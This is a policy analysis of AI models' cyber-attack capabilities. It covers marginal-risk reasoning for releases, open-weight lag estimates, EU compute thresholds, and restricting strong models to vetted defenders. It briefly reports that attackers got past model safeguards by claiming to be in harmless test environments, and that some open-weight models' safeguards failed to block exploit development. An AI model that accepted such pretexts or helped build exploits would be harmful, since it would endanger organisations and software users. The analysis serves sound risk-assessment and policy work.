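Worst-case testing can be criticised for combining several assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker has the best harness, enough money and plenty of time, and, as in AISI's ranges, nobody is trying to stop the attack. A real attacker also has to choose a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Astra averaged 52 per cent in Irregular's evasion tasks. At that rate, an intrusion that required five independent steps of the same difficulty, with no retries, would go unnoticed about 4 per cent of the time.

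Saturated tests cause the opposite error. Once a model scores 100 per cent, no harness, extra training or larger budget can raise the score, so the measured elicitation gap is zero however much an attacker could improve the model. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag test and another that it had used for the High threshold because models had saturated them. It replaced them partly with harder tests, including 22 challenges based on the kind of software used to contain its models. Astra solved ten of these and Sol solved one, a difference that the older tests could not have shown.

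Both errors can affect the same result. Memory probably inflated Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, and the score also doesn't measure anything Astra could do beyond the test's hardest task. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Which error matters more depends on the kind of attack. A test range without defenders may greatly exaggerate the danger of an intrusion. But attackers develop exploit chains on private copies of the software, where there are no defenders, so worst-case testing is fairly realistic for building a chain. It is much less realistic for using one against an organisation that monitors its network.

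## Judging the risk that each ingredient adds

Whether to publish a model depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing it adds to what is already possible without it. If attackers could already do as much with other models, withholding this one would protect nobody, so knowing what its strongest version can do isn't enough to decide. The same question applies to datasets and harnesses, although the answer may differ by ingredient.

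### The marginal-risk argument

The argument for a release usually has four premises:

1. Attackers can already do a certain amount with the models, tools and people available to them.
2. The release would let them do only a little more.
3. Few attackers would benefit, or those who did would cause little extra damage.
4. Defenders would gain at least as much as attackers.

The damage a release adds can be written as

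Σ (n′_g p′_g − n_g p_g) h_g − D

where the sum runs over groups of attackers. For each group g, n is the number of attacks it attempts, p is the share that succeed and h is the average damage from a success. The marks show the values after the release, before defenders respond, and D is the damage that defenders prevent by using the release themselves.

Suppose a release raises experts' success rate from 30 to 33 per cent and beginners' from 0.1 to 2 per cent. If experts make 100 attempts a year and beginners make 1,000, the release adds three successful attacks by experts and 19 by beginners. If it also doubles the number of beginners' attempts, it adds 39 by beginners. Beginners add more risk in both cases, but experts would add more if each of their attacks did 20 times as much damage as a beginner's.

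OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss shows how much a risk judgment depends on the choice of baseline. In the cyber tests, Wallace and colleagues compared the model only with o3, which scored higher. But o3 was a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor and ban its users. An attacker who wanted to avoid that oversight would have gained more from gpt-oss than you would expect from the scores. Closed models still belong in the baseline, because attackers use them too. Mother Jones reports that the criminals who targeted Latin American banks apparently got past some safeguards by telling the models they were working in harmless test environments.

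A release may also add much more risk in combination with other ingredients than alone. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that cyber risk increasingly depends on the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen is a contractor with an interest in the subject, but the results with Incalmo, the harness built for network attacks, support its point. There is less evidence on who gains. Help Net Security notes that even AISI's December tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

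Defenders have one advantage specific to exploit chains, because fixing any necessary flaw breaks the chain. If they have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding and fixing each flaw before an attacker can use it, a particular chain of four flaws survives only 6 per cent of the time. An attacker with two interchangeable flaws for each step would still have a complete chain 32 per cent of the time. These figures assume that users install the fixes, which can take much longer than finding the flaws.

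### When small releases add up

A series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each one passes a marginal-risk test. For example, an attack might have ten equally hard, independent steps, and three successive models might raise the success rate per step from 80 to 85, then 90, then 95 per cent. Each model improves on the last by only five points, but the chance of completing the attack rises from 11 to 60 per cent. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, they never have to justify the total increase.

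Open-weight models may be an example. Forkast (2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32 per cent for Kimi K3, released the following month, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. If each new release added another eight points, six more releases would take open-weight models past that average, and each would look like a modest advance. Progress is unlikely to be so regular, and the hardest parts of ExploitBench may take models longer.

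Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in the gpt-oss study. They judged the model's marginal risk to be small, but warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single large step, so they recommended considering absolute risk as well. A developer could also compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, so that earlier releases don't keep raising the baseline.

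An absolute limit is harder to justify once an equally capable model is public, because one developer's refusal to publish another then achieves little and denies people its benefits. But two companies planning similar releases could each correctly say that theirs adds no risk if the other goes ahead, even though the two releases together might add a great deal. A limit works much better if it binds both companies before either publishes.

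### Open weights and the lag behind closed models

AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lag the best closed models by 4 to 7 months at cyber tasks, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the strongest closed model even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than seven months, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better.

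Other estimates of the gap are mostly a little longer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts that model about eight months behind, but this covers general ability as well as cyber skill. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Using Epoch AI's cyber index, Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This is at the upper end of AISI's range and gives no sign that the gap has kept closing, although the two estimates use different tests.

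Kimi K3 shows why a lag in months can be misleading. AISI and CAISI tested it jointly before Moonshot AI published its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent leading models. Its ExploitBench score was about half of Mythos Preview's early 60 per cent, if both scores were calculated in the same way. AISI had already cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match those two models between August and November 2026. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant, if the best closed models are improving faster than before.

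Models with published weights are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but every attempt would fail if the model couldn't complete a necessary step.

Released weights also can't be withdrawn, and their developer can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or cut anyone off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development even before the weights came out. CAISI found the same for GLM-5.2, and added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

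The same openness helps defenders. A hospital or government agency can run a model on its own computers without sending sensitive code to another company, adapt it to its own systems, and not worry that the provider will withdraw it. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires access to weights. These benefits are part of D in the formula, but nobody has measured them on the same scale as the extra attacks.

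### What the lag means once others improve a model

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. Part of that time may disappear when attackers improve an open-weight model. Roughly, the time left is

W = L − e − d

where L is the measured lag, e is the number of months of progress that extra training or a better harness supplies, and d is the time defenders need to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. With a lag of six months, an improvement worth two months and a repair time of three, defenders have one month to spare.

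Nobody has measured e for a complete exploit chain. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. Fine-tuning raised Qwen 3.5's score on CyberGym above Kimi K2.7's, so the effect could be large for triggering flaws. The same training might save much less time on a sandbox escape.

The effect of a harness depends on why a model fails. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of AISI's cyber range, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. A harness could more easily make up for poor planning than for a missing technique. Defenders can also use public harnesses, often with stronger closed models, so a new harness shortens the time they have to prepare only if it helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

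### Applying the argument to the other ingredients

General training on code is the hardest ingredient to withhold, because developers need it to sell better programming models. Only a few companies can afford to do it at the highest level. The training also makes models better at attacking software and at finding and repairing flaws, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that this effect may be large. A company can't remove the attack skill from a model without retraining it, so the practical decision is how to release the model.

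Security datasets and training environments are much cheaper to supply. Universities, companies and capable individuals can build them, and once they are published, others can use them without repeating the work. A well-funded state group could probably build its own environments, so publication may help it less than it helps a smaller group that already has enough computing power. Defenders can use similar material to train models that repair code, as CyberForge did. The evidence that such material helps attackers does not cover complete exploit chains.

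A harness needs no training run, so people can use it with a new model almost immediately. Its developer can stop maintaining it but can't recall copies that others already have. Companies use the same software to test their own networks, and some public harnesses leave traces that help defenders recognise an attack. The evidence that harnesses help models is much stronger for network attacks than for browser exploits.

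Expert labour is scarce and expensive, but an attacker who hires a specialist gains judgement that no current dataset supplies. XBOW's Chrome chain is the best evidence that such expertise matters. If the employer stops paying the specialist, the project may end, unless the specialist has put the method into a harness or training examples. The same specialists also find and report flaws for defenders.

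Researchers sometimes deliberately exclude this human contribution. Wei and colleagues allowed no outside help in their experiments because they couldn't have told whether the model or the outside source had created the risk. This makes sense when deciding what risk to attribute to a model, but the results are a poor guide to the total danger because attackers will accept help from anywhere.

### Rules tied to training computation

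Regulators often decide which models need scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them, because developers can estimate it before training starts. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, and its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including some cyber risks.

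The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies another company's model takes on these duties. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses a third of the original training computation. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

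The one-third criterion still appears to stand. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) had no listed replacement in May 2026, and the law firm CMS's guide, *General-purpose AI models*, treated it as current in June. But the Commission may change it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the computation threshold among the year's priorities. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to an update by April, although experts and governments had urged one. Raising the 10^25 threshold would also raise the fallback threshold for modifiers.

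Fine-tuning on a small dataset falls far below these thresholds. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a modifier who kept the number of parameters the same would have to train on about a third as much data as the original developer. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need five trillion. CTF-Dojo used about 486 successful attempts, which at 30,000 tokens each would total about 15 million tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to generate its own attempts, but it would probably still fall far below the thresholds.

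An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision usually used for training. The Princeton experiment's eight hours of H100 time therefore allowed no more than 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of even the lower fallback threshold. At about the same hourly price, a million dollars would buy at most 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the threshold for a model with systemic risk. A harness uses no training computation, so it can never reach either threshold, however much it improves an attack.

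The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, which spares developers who adapt a model for harmless uses from a heavy burden. It also says the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Because the guidelines call the one-third criterion "indicative", the Commission could perhaps treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. The FAQ leaves less room for this, since it says modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one-third.

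Below that threshold, the original provider must still assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, even if it has published the weights. Any further training by the provider counts as development of the same model, however little computation it uses. The main gap is a modification by somebody else that uses little computation. The original provider may not know about it, and the modifier has no comparable duty to test it.

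Other legal approaches put more responsibility on the original developer. Wei and colleagues mention American liability law, which may require a developer to consider foreseeable modifications. They also cite SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered versions of a model fine-tuned within a specified compute limit. Both approaches suit security training that uses little compute better than the one-third rule does, but a developer might be blamed for changes it can't control.

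Enforcement has limits too. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. These powers give companies a strong reason to test models before release, but they do little about weights that people have already downloaded or a criminal who fine-tunes a model and never puts it on the market.

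### Publishing benchmarks, datasets and harnesses

One argument for publication is that outsiders can't confirm a company's claims about attack skill without comparable tests. Public tasks also let researchers find mistakes in the grading, and defenders can use the same tests to choose a model for finding flaws. Wei and colleagues published their code, so others can repeat the experiment with newer models and larger budgets.

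A good security benchmark, with its tasks and verifier, can also serve as a training environment. Publishing it may therefore help people train models in the skill it was meant to measure, and later models may learn the answers.

The risk that publication adds depends on what is published. A score or a general description of a method gives an attacker little help. Tasks and a verifier save more effort, and records of successful, difficult attacks would save the most, since someone could train a model on them directly. Wallace and colleagues described their training of gpt-oss at a high level but did not release the fine-tuned weights. They judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the help this gave attackers.

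Benchmark researchers could make a similar compromise by publishing their methods, results and some older tasks, while sharing recent flaws and the records of successful attempts only with vetted testers. Outsiders would find it harder to spot errors in the private part, so independent auditors would need access to it. Harness developers could publish the tools for scanning and reporting but withhold the parts that carry out attacks. That would slow down less skilled users most, because experienced attackers can write the missing parts themselves.

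### Limiting strong models to vetted defenders

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners under Project Glasswing. Its reasons, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, were to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. OpenAI's trusted-access scheme, Daybreak, works on a similar principle.

In marginal-risk terms, vetting users is meant to let defenders benefit from a model before attackers gain the same ability. It is most useful while no equivalent open-weight model exists, and its value depends on how much defenders can fix in that time. Unless someone steals the model, developers can also revoke access, whereas they can't recall released weights.

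One objection to restricting access is that the people who need help most may not qualify. A large software company can apply and assign a team to the results, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may have neither the time nor the credentials. The providers also decide who counts as a defender, which gives a few companies considerable influence over other people's security.

Fixing flaws may be slower than finding them. Mother Jones reports that large technology providers and open-source projects now disclose about 600 critical vulnerabilities in a typical month, compared with a couple of dozen a few years ago. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the process of fixing October's PHP flaws was slow and manual and would not keep up with the number expected in the coming months.

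The PHP case also complicates the argument for restricting access. Researchers had largely forgotten this type of flaw because it seemed too hard to exploit. In August, some of them found a way to exploit it with help from new Google and OpenAI models. Mother Jones describes both models as released, so wider access helped defenders here, but attackers might have used them to make the same discovery.

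The flaws were among a run of serious disclosures known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats this as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also suggests that the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet's software. If he is right, a temporary rise in disclosures could leave software safer. Vetted access makes that outcome more likely if providers also fund and staff repairs and extend access to small maintainers.

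### The ingredients compared

The costs in this table are those of supplying or using an ingredient, and the last column concerns its effect on attacks.

| Ingredient | Who can supply it | Cost | Can it be withdrawn? | Defensive use | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model weights | Developers able to train a strong model | Very high to create, free to copy, cheap to run | No | Private hosting, adaptation and safety research | Strong for the models' abilities, weaker for added harm |
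| General code training | Developers of leading models | Very high, but already part of commercial development | The skill, only by retraining; access, if the weights stay private | Writing safer code, finding and repairing flaws | Suggestive, with no controlled comparison |
| Security datasets and training environments | Universities, companies and skilled individuals | Moderate to build, low to reuse | No, once people have copies | Training models to find and repair flaws | Good for puzzles and triggering known flaws, none for full chains |
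| Harnesses | Companies, researchers and independent programmers | Low to download, higher to build for a difficult target | No, though old versions may become less useful | Authorised testing and automated repair | Strong for simulated networks, limited for exploit chains |
| Expert labour | A small number of specialists | High salaries and often months of preparation | Yes, except for knowledge already written down | Finding, checking and fixing flaws | One well-documented Chrome chain, contribution unmeasured |
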